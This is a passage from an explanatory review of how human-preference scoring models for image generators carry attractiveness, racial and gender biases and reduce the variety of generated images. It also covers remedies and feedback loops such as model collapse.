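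The team next edited 100 celebrity photographs with software that can strengthen or weaken one facial attribute at a time, and calculated how strongly each of 40 attributes correlated with the scores from several models. "Attractive" had the strongest correlation in four preference models: HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and the 2024 model MPS (0.49). For ImageReward, its correlation was 0.30, and three other attributes correlated more strongly.

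The correlations are much weaker for ordinary generated faces, which also differ in pose, lighting and background. In a later test with five generators, including a version of FLUX.2, the correlations for the same four models ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. Even at 0.35, attractiveness would account for about 12% of the variation in scores. But reward training and noise searches could exploit a small advantage thousands of times.

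### A control that learned from people

Mannering and colleagues included CLIP and the LAION predictor as controls because, in their view, neither learned from human preferences. "Attractive" wasn't among the five strongest correlates of either score, and they suggest that the bias appears only when developers train a model on human preferences.

This is fair for CLIP but wrong for the LAION predictor, which learned from people's votes and ratings. That predictor did not have a strong attractiveness bias, so learning from human judgments does not always produce one.

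With the LAION predictor in the right group, the experiment compares two kinds of human judgment, so it is weaker evidence about whether human judgment is the cause. Several differences could explain why the LAION predictor is less sensitive to attractiveness. Many of the contest photographs it learned from probably showed no faces. Its makers also left CLIP unchanged, whereas the developers of PickScore and HPSv2.1 retrained it, which could have made it more sensitive to small differences between faces.

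The LAION predictor's scores also vary with facial features. Blond hair, a pointy nose, earrings and arched eyebrows went with higher scores, and a moustache went with lower ones. These were the five strongest correlations. Most of these features are more typical of women in celebrity photographs, though Mannering and colleagues see no pattern in the list. The list fits the caption results for women, but both pieces of evidence are indirect.

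### Younger and more feminine faces

Unlike Abdel Magid and colleagues, Mannering and colleagues also retrained two generators. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise HPSv2.1 and a small generator of celebrity faces to raise PickScore. In both cases, a separate model that predicts attractiveness gave the faces higher ratings as training went on. The faces also became younger and more often female, and training on PickScore commonly turned non-White faces White.

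This last result seems to conflict with the noise searches of Abdel Magid and colleagues, in which PickScore slightly reduced the share of White people. The same score can have different effects on different generators. The celebrity generator had learned from a collection of mostly glamorous portraits, so training may have moved its faces towards the most common type in that collection.

Noise searches with HPSv2.1 could override a request for an unattractive face. With the generator PixArt-α and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the pictures' average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a related test with 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male.

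The direction of the gender shift depends on the score and the prompt. When Abdel Magid and colleagues raised the ImageReward scores of pictures of people at work, the classifier relabelled more than 39% of the women as men. Raising HPSv2.1, by contrast, may make a portrait more feminine.

### Beauty in generated faces

Several studies have measured beauty norms in generated images without testing any taste predictor. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated 5,984 images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite, a generator trained on "safe for work" images. They found that 86.5% of the people had lighter skin and 74% looked young, and that 22% of the images contained explicit content. Prompts with traits that people often consider unattractive, such as "a wide nose", led to more sexualised images regardless of the person's gender.

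*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) calls preferential treatment based on appearance "algorithmic lookism", and tests for it in faces generated by Stable Diffusion and in software that classifies people by gender. The prompts for those faces asked for attractive or unattractive people, but most users don't mention attractiveness in their prompts.

In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 27 generators for pictures of people, such as "a Nigerian female doctor", without mentioning looks. 550 American adults then rated the attractiveness of the people in a sample of the pictures on a scale from 1 to 7. Photographs of real people averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with enough rated pictures averaged higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points.

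The gap appears to be shrinking in newer generators according to automated measures, but not according to human ratings. For Midjourney, the automated gap fell by more than half between versions 6 and 8, while the gap in human ratings grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points. The human ratings are better evidence of what people find attractive, because the automated measures were trained on real photographs and may miss what appeals to people in recent generated ones.

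The extra attractiveness is unevenly distributed. Alvero and colleagues used three automated measures. One, trained on ratings by observers in China, ranked White faces highest, and another ranked Korean faces highest. But all three ranked Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian faces lowest.

These measures could themselves be biased, so the team also applied them to photographs of real people. On the measure trained on Chinese ratings, the gap between the scores of White and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated pictures. The generators therefore widened a gap that already existed in the scores for real people.

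These pictures can also affect how people judge real people. In a hiring experiment with 570 participants, those who saw applications from real people mixed with applications showing very attractive generated faces chose 72.5% of the real candidates for an interview, compared with 77.4% among participants who saw only unaltered real faces. The researchers had picked generated faces that averaged 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness, so ordinary generated pictures might have less effect.

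### Whether the raters are to blame

Besides a narrow group of raters, possible causes of all this include the base model, CLIP, and preferences that most people share.

The base model can explain much of what Alvero and colleagues found. Professional portraits and advertisements, which are common on the web, tend to show good-looking people. The researchers say they can't separate the effects of preference training, filtering, training data and the design of the generator, because all four change between releases.

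CLIP probably contributes to the occupational stereotypes and to some of the racial shift. Without preference training, it moved about a third of Black people into the White group. But PickScore and HPSv2 both started from versions of CLIP, and one ended up at 8% and the other at 86%. Preference training, or the choice of data for it, must have made a difference.

That difference doesn't match the raters' likely backgrounds. PickScore, whose volunteers came from mostly Western social media, barely moved Black people into the White group, while ImageReward, whose annotators probably worked in China, strongly favoured White people and ranked Asian people lowest. If raters simply preferred people who looked like themselves, the results should be closer to the reverse. PickScore also had the largest effect on nudity, so its weak effect on race doesn't mean that it changed the pictures less overall.

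Another plausible explanation is the images that raters had to choose from. If a generator makes White faces with fewer flaws, careful raters will choose more White faces, and the preference model may learn to reward White faces as well as the lack of flaws. Instructions and prompts could matter too. Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own prompts and picked what they liked, and Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. ImageReward's annotators had to rank harmful images low. These differences may be why PickScore sexualised people more than ImageReward did, although ImageReward also sexualised women and men unequally with one of the three generators.

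Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, come closest to tracing bias from the raters' choices to the output. They found a preference for White people in HPD v2 and Pick-a-Pic, and a stronger one in the preference models trained on them. They then used these models to train a video generator and prompted it for videos of people doing 42 everyday activities, such as baking or driving. The training shifted the balance of men and women in the direction each preference model favoured. It also made a person's apparent gender and ethnicity more stable from frame to frame, so a stereotyped portrayal was more likely to last for the whole video.

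This is good evidence that preference data can pass on a skew, but it doesn't show that different raters would have chosen differently. The two datasets came from very different groups, and both favoured White people. The PickScore result also conflicts with the noise searches, which again suggests that the generator and the prompts affect the outcome.

A preference for attractive people is the bias most likely to be widely shared. Psychologists have long documented a halo effect, in which people credit attractive individuals with other good qualities. In Leder and colleagues' study in Vienna, people agreed much more about faces than about abstract art. A larger and more varied group of raters would probably still prefer attractive faces, though its members might disagree more about which faces are attractive.

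None of these studies tested rater skew directly. To do that, researchers would need to have groups of different ages, genders and nationalities judge the same pictures, then train a separate copy of the same preference model on each group's choices. The choice of raters would matter if the models favoured different people, but new raters would not solve the problem if all the models favoured young White women.

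### Remedies

Rewording the instructions is the easiest remedy. In Mannering and colleagues' study, attractiveness influenced participants less when they judged fidelity than when they judged by aesthetic preference. But the improvement was small. In the simulated leaderboard, the attractive generated faces led by about 131 points under the aesthetic instruction and by 117 under the fidelity instruction.

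ImageReward's procedure may be less prone to attractiveness bias. Its annotators described each image and rated its quality before ranking it, which may have drawn their attention away from the looks of the person pictured. Participants who took longer over the survey also tended to show less of this bias, but that trend could be due to chance.

Developers can also correct a finished score. Mannering and colleagues replace the original score $S$ with

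$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

where $A$ is the face's predicted attractiveness. If attractive faces score too high, $\beta_0$ is negative and lowers their scores. The team chose the two constants to minimise

$$\lVert S-\hat S\rVert^2 + \lambda\, I(A;\hat S)$$

The first term keeps the new score close to the old one. In the second, $I$ is mutual information, the average value of PMI, which Taylor and colleagues used for single words. It is zero when the score is independent of attractiveness. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the correction relative to keeping the score unchanged.

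For faces made with Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four preference models and five generators, no correlation was higher than 0.11 afterwards. The team set the constants separately for each pair of preference model and generator, using 1,000 pictures, so a developer would need to set them again for a new generator.

The correction depends on another model's attractiveness ratings, which are based on the judgments of people with their own biases. If that model rates older faces low, the correction will raise their scores, which may be welcome, but it will also raise the scores of badly lit faces if the model rates those low. The researchers didn't train a generator on the corrected score, so it's unclear whether doing so would make the generated faces more ordinary.

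Changing the preference model's training data takes more work but has been shown to affect what a generator makes. Cai and colleagues altered the mix of people in the preference data, trained new preference models on it, and found that these could steer the video generator towards a more balanced mix. Developers who do this have to decide what the right mix is, for example whether pictures of nurses should match today's workforce or show equal numbers of women and men.

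Other methods correct the generator rather than the score. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to steer each picture away from a biased version of a concept while the generator is making it. The paper reports more variety in gender, ethnicity and age in pictures of nurses, firefighters and CEOs, with little effect on image quality. The method needs no retraining and adds almost no computing time. But a developer who then used HPSv2 to pick the best of several pictures could undo part of the correction, because the White CEO might again get the highest score.

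## Whether taste predictors make generated images look alike

A generator that draws every CEO as the same kind of person has lost one form of variety. According to the fourth premise, taste predictors also make generated images more alike in style and composition. This is stylistic homogenization, a measurable fall in the variety of a set of images, and a claim about it has to name the set. Four sets matter here:

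- Images for one prompt: a user asks for eight foxes and gets nearly the same fox eight times.
- Images across prompts: foxes, kitchens and streets all come out in the same golden light.
- Outputs of different models: generators from different companies make similar pictures for the same prompt.
- Pictures in circulation: the images people see online become more alike, whatever their origin.

Variety can fall in one of these sets and stay the same in another. Suppose two generators, North and South, both make pictures of foxes and lighthouses, half as photographs and half as watercolours. Users post equal numbers of each subject from each generator. The table shows how often two randomly chosen pictures have the same style, at the start and after three possible changes.

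| Situation | Same prompt, same generator | Different prompts, same generator | Same prompt, different generators | Posted pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Foxes always watercolours, lighthouses always photographs | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| North makes only watercolours, South only photographs | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Generators unchanged, but users post only watercolours | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

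In the second and third rows of figures, a user who asks for eight foxes gets eight in the same style, but someone browsing the posts sees the same mix of styles as before. In the last row, the generators are as varied as before, and only the posts have become less varied.

### How researchers measure variety

The most common measure is the average distance between pairs of images:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

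Here $n$ is the number of images and $d$ is a distance calculated by a neural network. LPIPS compares two images region by region, so it responds to texture and layout. It can give a large distance between two images of the same fox if the fox stands further to the left in one of them. DINO distance compares a summary of each whole image and responds more to content, such as the subject and setting, so it can miss a colour scheme that all the images share. DreamSim is a third distance, designed to match people's judgments of similarity.

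The average distance between images also doesn't show how they group together. Suppose a set of eight images contains only two different pictures, each repeated four times, and the distance between the two is 1. The average distance across all pairs is 0.57. Eight different images that are all 0.57 apart have the same average, although most people would call that set more varied.

The Vendi score separates these cases by estimating how many distinct images a set contains. Let $K$ be the table of similarities between the images, with 1 for an image compared with itself, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. Then

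$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

If similarity is 1 minus distance, the repeated pictures score 2 and the eight different ones score about 5.3. The score runs from 1 to the number of images, so a 2 means something different for four images than for eight. The score also misses any differences that the network used to measure similarity doesn't detect.

None of these measures separates variety from failure. A generator that gets half its pictures wrong in different ways will look more varied than one that gets them all right. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) corrects for this by also comparing only the correct pictures. Across 200 prompts with eight pictures each, reward training lowered the average DINO distance between pictures for the same prompt from 0.36 to 0.24. On the 127 prompts with enough correct pictures, the distance between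 those pictures fell from 0.34 to 0.24, so fewer failures explain only a small part of the loss. They explain more of it for prompts about the relative positions of objects, though only seven such prompts had enough correct pictures to compare. The test was for correctness, not appeal, so these figures are weak evidence about taste.

### Why a score for single images favours one kind of picture

Reward training usually optimizes for a high average score over single images. Eight copies of a picture that scores 6 have the same average as eight different pictures that each score 6, so variety alone doesn't raise the average. If one kind of picture scores even slightly higher than the rest, the generator can raise its average by making more of that kind and fewer of the others.

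Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary theory. They treat a generator's output for a prompt as a mix of $K$ kinds of picture, which may differ in composition, lighting or style. Kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the output and has an average score of $\bar r_k$. The average reward and the change in each share during training are then

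$$J = \sum_k w_k \bar r_k, \qquad \frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\Big(\bar r_k - \sum_j w_j \bar r_j\Big)$$

A kind that scores above the current average grows, which raises the average, and kinds that used to be above it can then start to shrink. For two kinds, the equation gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \bar r_1 - \bar r_2$$

Suppose half the pictures of foxes are watercolours and half are photographs, and the watercolours score 0.1 higher on average. The watercolours' share rises to 73% after 10 units of training and 99% after 50. A smaller gap would only slow this down, and both kinds remain indefinitely only if their average scores are exactly equal.

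The equation has no penalty for moving away from the base model. With one, the training target is a mix that depends on the penalty's strength, as in the reward formula given earlier.

The same reasoning applies to different generators trained on the same score. Suppose watercolours make up 20% of North's images and 80% of South's before training, and score half a point higher than other images. With a strong penalty ($\beta = 0.5$), ideal training raises those shares to 40% and 92%, so the generators still differ a lot. With a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.1$), the shares rise to 97% and almost 100%. Companies that train hard on the same public score could therefore end up with similar generators even if their base models were very different.

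### Variety before and after training

Kang and colleagues trained two generators to raise the LAION score and measured the variety of their images before and after. They trained one with DRaFT, a method by Clark and colleagues that follows the score's gradient, and the other with their own method, which also penalises distance from the base model.

| Generator | Training | LAION score | Variety (DreamSim) | Variety (LPIPS) |
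| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDXL | None | 5.45 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| SDXL | DRaFT | 7.18 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| SDXL | Kang and colleagues' method | 7.86 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 5.46 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Kang and colleagues' method | 7.87 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

By the DreamSim measure, SDXL lost a third of its variety with DRaFT and about a fifth with the newer method. DRaFT also raised the score less, so the loss of variety doesn't depend only on how much the score rises.

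These figures mostly concern variety across prompts. Kang and colleagues used 45 animal names as prompts, made 32 pictures for each, and averaged the distances over all pairs of pictures. Only about 2% of those pairs show the same animal, so the fall mainly means that pictures of different animals came to resemble each other. In their examples of heavy training with DRaFT, the backgrounds and textures of different subjects turn into similar abstract patterns. They also show sets of pictures for single prompts, in which the older methods tend to produce repetitive pictures, but they give no separate figures for these. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025), which also uses the LAION score as a reward, reports separate LPIPS averages for all pictures and for pictures with the same prompt, so readers can see which kind of variety a method loses.

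Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for flow-matching generators. At the end of training, the average DreamSim distance between images was 0.128 with PickScore as the reward and 0.163 with HPSv3. Their charts show variety declining during training, but the researchers give no figure for the untrained generator, so the size of the decline is unclear.

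The generator trained on HPSv3 changed less than the one trained on PickScore, so its greater variety may not mean that HPSv3 has broader taste. A generator that changes less will usually lose less variety, whatever its reward. Liu and colleagues used FID, a distance between two sets of images, to measure how far each trained generator's pictures had moved from the base model's. The FID was 34 with HPSv3 and 56 with PickScore.

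*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compares several rewards using the same training method. All of them reduced variety. PickScore reduced it fastest, and a vision-language model's score meant to measure how well an image matches its prompt reduced it slowest. So a reward that isn't about taste can also make images more alike, though it may take longer.

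The paper also compares its training algorithm with Flow-GRPO. The new algorithm raised the reward much faster, but for the same gain in reward, both reduced variety by about the same amount. This seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that the method mattered a great deal. One possible reason is that only one of the two methods Kang and colleagues tested tied the generator to the base model.

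Variety can also fall without a separate taste predictor. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers train the generator directly on people's choices between images. Compared with a frozen copy of the base model, the generator gets better at predicting the noise in the image people chose and worse at predicting it in the one they rejected. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, applied DPO and a modified version of it to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, using the second release of Pick-a-Pic. They report that standard DPO gradually reduced variety and that their version kept more of it, as measured by both LPIPS and DINO. The gap widened during training. They show these results only in charts, so they can't be compared closely with Kang and colleagues' figures. If the finding holds, errors in a separate predictor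 can't be the only cause of the lost variety, because DPO doesn't use one.

### A higher score without less variety

Kim and colleagues found that their learned correction to the starting noise caused almost no loss of variety. They trained it for SDXL-Turbo with three different rewards, then made eight pictures for each of 100 new prompts and compared their variety with that of the uncorrected generator's pictures.

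| Reward | Score without correction | Score with correction | LPIPS variety kept | DINO variety kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION predictor | 5.34 | 5.46 | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| PickScore | 21.93 | 22.72 | 101.2% | 99.5% |
| ImageReward | 0.76 | 1.02 | 104.9% | 105.5% |

Variety never fell below 97.7% of its original level during the tracked training, so a taste predictor can raise scores without making the pictures for a prompt much more alike. Part of the explanation is that the correction depends on the starting noise, so different noises get different corrections and still lead to different pictures.

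But the LAION score rose by only 0.12 points, compared with up to 2.4 in Kang and colleagues' experiments, and smaller changes to a generator should reduce variety less. Also, the variety figures come from training step 800, while the settings list 5,000 steps, so the PickScore and ImageReward gains may come from later versions.

SDXL-Turbo's pictures also varied little before any optimisation. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, used it to make sets of four pictures and found an average Vendi score of 2.0, which means that four attempts at a prompt yielded about two distinct pictures.

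### Other reasons for sameness

Generators often produce little variety in the form their developers release them. In *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured the variety in sets of eight pictures from FLUX.1 [dev] and found an average Vendi score of 2.77. Adding random noise to the network's internal representation of the pictures made the results more varied, but adding the same kind of noise to the half-finished pictures damaged them. They conclude that the pictures look alike because their internal representations are too similar.

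This explains where the sameness arises in the network but not what caused it in training. FLUX.1 [dev] had probably received some preference training before its release, although Bhat and colleagues call it "pretrained", which might suggest that no taste predictor was involved. Taste predictors could therefore have caused its low variety, but at least four other causes are plausible.

One is guidance, a setting that makes a generator follow its prompt more closely. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

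$$\hat v = v_{\text{none}} + s\,(v_{\text{prompt}} - v_{\text{none}})$$

With $s = 1$, the generator uses its ordinary prediction for the prompt. Larger values push each picture toward whatever most distinguishes images with that caption from images in general. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization* reports that guidance greatly improves quality and match to the prompt but reduces variety, and that raising guidance during reward training reduces variety further. The experiments by Kang, Liu and Wang and their colleagues used values of $s$ between 3.5 and 7.5, so differences between their results may be partly due to this setting.

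Distillation may also make generated images look alike. Developers distil a slow generator by training a fast one to produce similar pictures in one or a few steps. Harrington and colleagues found Vendi scores of about 2.0 out of 4 for two distilled generators, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 [schnell]. They didn't run the same test on the slower generators these were distilled from, so the scores don't show how much variety distillation removed. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which newer generators, including a "Turbo" version, were more realistic but less varied than an older one. This is consistent with distillation reducing variety, but newer generators differ from older ones in many other ways.

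Detailed training captions may also make generated images look alike. If the captions describe every detail of an image, including light, camera angle and background, the network gets little practice at filling in details that a prompt leaves out. A short prompt like "a fox" might then produce the same typical fox each time. None of the experiments described here tested this explanation.

Finally, users may type similar prompts. If thousands of people copy "cinematic lighting, highly detailed" from one another, the pictures they post will look alike even if the generator can make many different images of the same subject. This copying doesn't change how much the images vary for any single prompt.

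Researchers could isolate the effect of the taste predictor by training several copies of one base model that differ only in the reward. One copy would use a predictor trained on real ratings. Another would use the same kind of predictor trained on shuffled ratings, with each image given another image's rating. The shuffled predictor would contain no information about anyone's taste but would still give training a score to maximize. A third copy could use a predictor trained on ratings from a broader group of people.

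All the copies would need the same prompts, starting noise and guidance. Researchers should also compare them at equal distances from the base model, because otherwise a reward that changes the generator faster would seem to reduce variety more. If real and shuffled ratings reduced variety equally, the cause would be training on a score in general. If real ratings reduced it more, people's taste would be part of the cause, and the third copy would show whether using other raters would preserve more variety.

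*Finite Difference Flow Optimization* comes closest to this design, since it changes the reward and keeps the method the same. But its rewards differ in what they measure and how quickly training raises them, as well as in whose judgments they were trained on. The before-and-after experiments also all concern rewards, so they don't show how much variety a generator loses when developers filter its training images by score.

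### Sameness across models and on art platforms

Studies of pictures that people share online give less direct evidence about taste predictors. In 2024, Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee published a study of more than 4 million artworks by over 50,000 users of an online art platform, some of whom had started to use image generators. After these users started, the subjects of their pictures became less novel on average, but their most novel subjects became more novel. Their visual style became less novel, both on average and in the pictures where it was most novel. These users also produced about 25% more work, and viewers were about 50% more likely to mark it as a favourite.

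Average novelty may have dropped because artists who made more work added many ordinary pictures to the same number of unusual ones. The fall in the most novel styles is harder to explain this way.

Taste predictors affected these results at most indirectly. Some generators available at the time, such as early Stable Diffusion, had learned from images that the LAION predictor selected. But the study couldn't separate the effect of that selection from the effects of the artists' prompts, the generators' other training, or the artists' choice of which pictures to post. By posting the pictures most likely to win favourites, artists could make the images on the platform more alike even if the generator's output were varied.

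In an experiment published in 2025, Arend Hintze and colleagues tested SDXL without artists. SDXL made a picture, another model captioned it, and the caption became SDXL's next prompt. After 100 rounds, 700 runs with varied starting prompts had converged on just 12 kinds of scene, including stormy lighthouses, grand interiors and cities at night.

No taste predictor scored or selected any of these pictures. SDXL's training may have biased it toward lighthouses, but the captions could produce the same effect without that bias. A caption leaves out much of what is unusual about a picture, and the generator fills the gap with something typical. After enough rounds, little of the starting prompt remains. So the experiment shows that pictures can converge without a taste score or any change to either model's weights.

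There is less evidence on whether different generators make similar pictures. In Harrington and colleagues' 2026 results, which cover two unrelated families of generators, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 [schnell] have almost identical Vendi scores. This means that each repeats itself about as much as the other, but their pictures could still differ, just as North and South in the example could each have only one style without sharing it.

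Alvero and colleagues' 2026 comparison of attractiveness is more relevant. All 23 generators with enough ratings made people who were more attractive on average than those in real photographs. Generators from different developers therefore share at least one tendency, though taste predictors are only one possible cause.

### Ways to keep variety

Developers can reward variety directly. Liu and colleagues have the generator make a group of pictures for the same prompt, sort them into clusters by DreamSim distance, and give a bonus to pictures in small clusters:

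$$R_i = Q_i + \beta\sqrt{\frac{N}{n_k}}$$

Here $Q_i$ is the picture's ordinary score, $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus, $N$ is the number of pictures in the group and $n_k$ is the number in the picture's cluster. If fifteen of sixteen elephants face the viewer and one stands in profile, $\sqrt{N/n_k}$ is 4 for the one in profile and about 1.03 for the others. In one training run, a rare side view of an elephant appeared at step 720, and the bonus kept such views from disappearing. A badly malformed elephant could also form its own cluster, so the method relies on the ordinary score to limit such failures.

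Another option is a stronger tie to the base model, and its timing matters. Liu and colleagues had pictures share the early part of the denoising process and found that the first third of the steps accounted for about two-thirds of the variety. These steps settle the composition, while later ones mostly refine details. The usual penalty divides the difference between the trained generator and the base model by the amount of random noise in the step:

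$$\text{penalty}_t \propto \frac{\lVert \bar x_{\text{trained}} - \bar x_{\text{base}}\rVert^2}{\sigma_t^2}$$

The penalty is divided by the noise $\sigma_t^2$, which is largest in the early steps, so the penalty is weakest where it would preserve the most variety. Liu and colleagues removed the division and applied the penalty only to the first four steps.

With both changes, the trained generators were 14% to 19% more varied as measured by DreamSim, and their scores rose slightly. Part of the gain in variety may reflect the choice of measure, since the bonus also uses DreamSim. The comparison also somewhat favors the new method, because the ordinary version of Flow-GRPO had no penalty for moving away from the base model. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out because it slowed the rise in quality too much, which suggests that keeping a generator close to its base model usually limits how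 fast it improves.

Kang and colleagues found that a tie to the base model doesn't always preserve variety. At nearly the same LAION score, an older method with such a tie had a DreamSim variety of 0.24, while their own method had 0.53.

Wang and colleagues use a penalty that ties the network more closely to the base model in directions to which the base model is very sensitive, since changing the network's noise predictions in those directions tends to produce unnatural pictures. Training has more freedom in other directions. On one standard set of prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained this way scored higher than with standard DPO on both PickScore (22.01 against 21.55) and the LAION score (5.81 against 5.42), so the added variety in their charts came without a loss in either score.

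Developers can also optimise a whole set of pictures together, without retraining. Harrington and colleagues adjust the starting noise of four pictures to raise

$$\lambda_q \cdot \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} r(x_i) \;+\; \lambda_d \cdot \text{variety}(x_1,\dots,x_4)$$

The weights $\lambda_q$ and $\lambda_d$ balance the set's average score against its variety, and another term keeps the noise realistic. With HPSv2 as the score, SDXL-Turbo's Vendi score rose from 2.0 to the maximum of 4.0, partly because the method optimizes a variety term closely related to the Vendi score. But DreamSim variety, which the method didn't optimize, also rose by about three-quarters. Variety increased even though the method used a taste predictor throughout, which suggests that the harm to variety comes largely from scoring pictures one at a time.

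Bhat and colleagues make pictures more varied without using scores. Early in denoising, they push the internal representations of eight pictures apart, then pass them through the same part of the network again to correct unnatural results. This raised the time per picture from 1.59 to 1.70 seconds. A rival method that starts many pictures and keeps the eight most varied did about as well but took up to 4.55 seconds.

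The table shows how much the methods lower the score. The variety figures are average DreamSim distances. They can be compared only within a row, because the prompts and settings differ between rows.

| Method | Generator | Variety without | Variety with | Score without | Score with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues: bonus and early ties | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.128 | 0.152 | PickScore 0.881 | 0.884 |
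| Liu and colleagues: bonus and early ties | FLUX.1 [dev] | 0.138 | 0.158 | PickScore 0.875 | 0.878 |
| Harrington and colleagues: sets of four | SDXL-Turbo | 0.262 | 0.457 | HPSv2 0.284 | 0.292 |
| Harrington and colleagues: sets of four | FLUX.1 [schnell] | 0.307 | 0.446 | HPSv2 0.304 | 0.293 |
| Bhat and colleagues: internal features | FLUX.1 [dev] | 0.27 | 0.40 | CLIP fit to the prompt 32.4 | 32.1 |

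The score rose in three of the five rows, and any drop was small. The clearest drop was for FLUX.1 [schnell], whose average HPSv2 score fell by about 4%. This may not mean the pictures were worse, because a predictor that scores one style higher than others will give lower scores to a set that includes other styles.

Raising a variety score does not always produce the kind of variety people want. Harrington and colleagues tried several variety terms and found that each produced a different kind of image set. Users preferred the sets optimised with measures of the whole group, such as the Vendi score, to those optimised for average DINO distance.

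The bonus, the sets of four and the internal adjustments all compare pictures made for the same prompt. A generator could therefore draw eight different foxes and eight different kitchens and still give all sixteen the same golden light.

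## What happens when generated images return to the training data

If a generator gives foxes and kitchens the same golden light and people post the pictures, a later generator may learn that pictures usually have golden light. The fifth premise is that results return in this way. They can do so by three routes:

- Image loop: generated images become training images for a later generator.
- Rater loop: raters judge generated images, and a later taste predictor learns from their judgments.
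- Exposure loop: people see so many generated images that their taste changes, which changes what they later like, vote for or choose.

When a Midjourney user clicks to enlarge one of four generated images, that click can feed both the image loop and the rater loop. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that the public dataset JourneyDB contains only images that users enlarged. A generator trained on JourneyDB is therefore part of the image loop. If a company also trains a preference model on these clicks, treating each as a choice of one image over three others, they feed the rater loop too.

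Older taste predictors already learned partly from ratings of AI-made images, which made up a third of the LAION predictor's training set. Raters can choose only among the pictures they see. Suppose 95% of a generator's pictures have golden light. Only 9.5% of random pairs then contain one picture with it and one without, compared with 50% if half the pictures had it. Choices between the other pairs can't show whether people like golden light, so if people have tired of it, the next predictor could easily fail to reflect that.

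### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define "model collapse" as a decay over successive generations of models, in which each generation's output pollutes the training data of the next. Early on, the models lose rare kinds of example. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. People often use the term more broadly, for any harm from generated training data.

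The main cause of model collapse is chance. Suppose one in 1,000 of a generator's pictures is a woodcut, and the next generator learns from 1,000 of those pictures taken at random. There is a 37% chance that none of them is a woodcut, in which case all later generators in the line lose the style, even if everybody loves woodcuts. Larger datasets slow model collapse because a random million pictures would almost certainly include hundreds of woodcuts. But when people choose the pictures and consistently pass over woodcuts, a larger dataset doesn't slow the loss, because it only records their dislike more precisely.

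Selecting pictures for quality can also hide the decay. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained generators of faces and handwritten digits on the output of their predecessors. When the output was sampled at random, both quality and variety fell. When they set each generator to favour its more typical, cleaner pictures, quality held up but variety fell faster. Someone judging one picture at a time might not notice the loss. The researchers regard hand-picking the best pictures as a similar bias.

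In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of "model collapse" in 28 papers. In one face experiment, the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this a collapse, but another did not. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions unrealistically assume developers discard all their old data after each round. They still take the loss of rare cases seriously.

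### How picking images works like reward training

Ferbach and colleagues studied the image loop when people choose which pictures go back in. Each round of their model has three steps:

1. The generator makes K images.
2. A user picks one of them.
3. The next generator learns from the picked images alone and reproduces their mix exactly.

The user's choice is partly random:

$$P(\text{user picks } x_k)=\frac{e^{\,r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\,r(x_j)}}$$

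Here $r(x)$ is how much users like image $x$. For two images, PickScore uses the same formula. But nobody needs to build a taste predictor or calculate $r$, because the mix of picked images already reflects the users' taste.

Suppose half of a generator's foxes are watercolours and half are photographs. Users see two images at a time, and when they see one of each, they pick the watercolour twice as often as the photograph. If watercolours make up a share $p$ of the output, both images are watercolours with probability $p^2$, and there is one of each with probability $2p(1-p)$. The share in the next generator is therefore

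$$p' = p^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 2p(1-p) = \frac{p(4-p)}{3}$$

The share of watercolours rises from 50% to 58%, 66% and then 74% over the first three rounds. It reaches 98% after ten rounds and tends towards 100%, although users would still pick the photograph in a third of pairs that contain one of each.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises every round by at least

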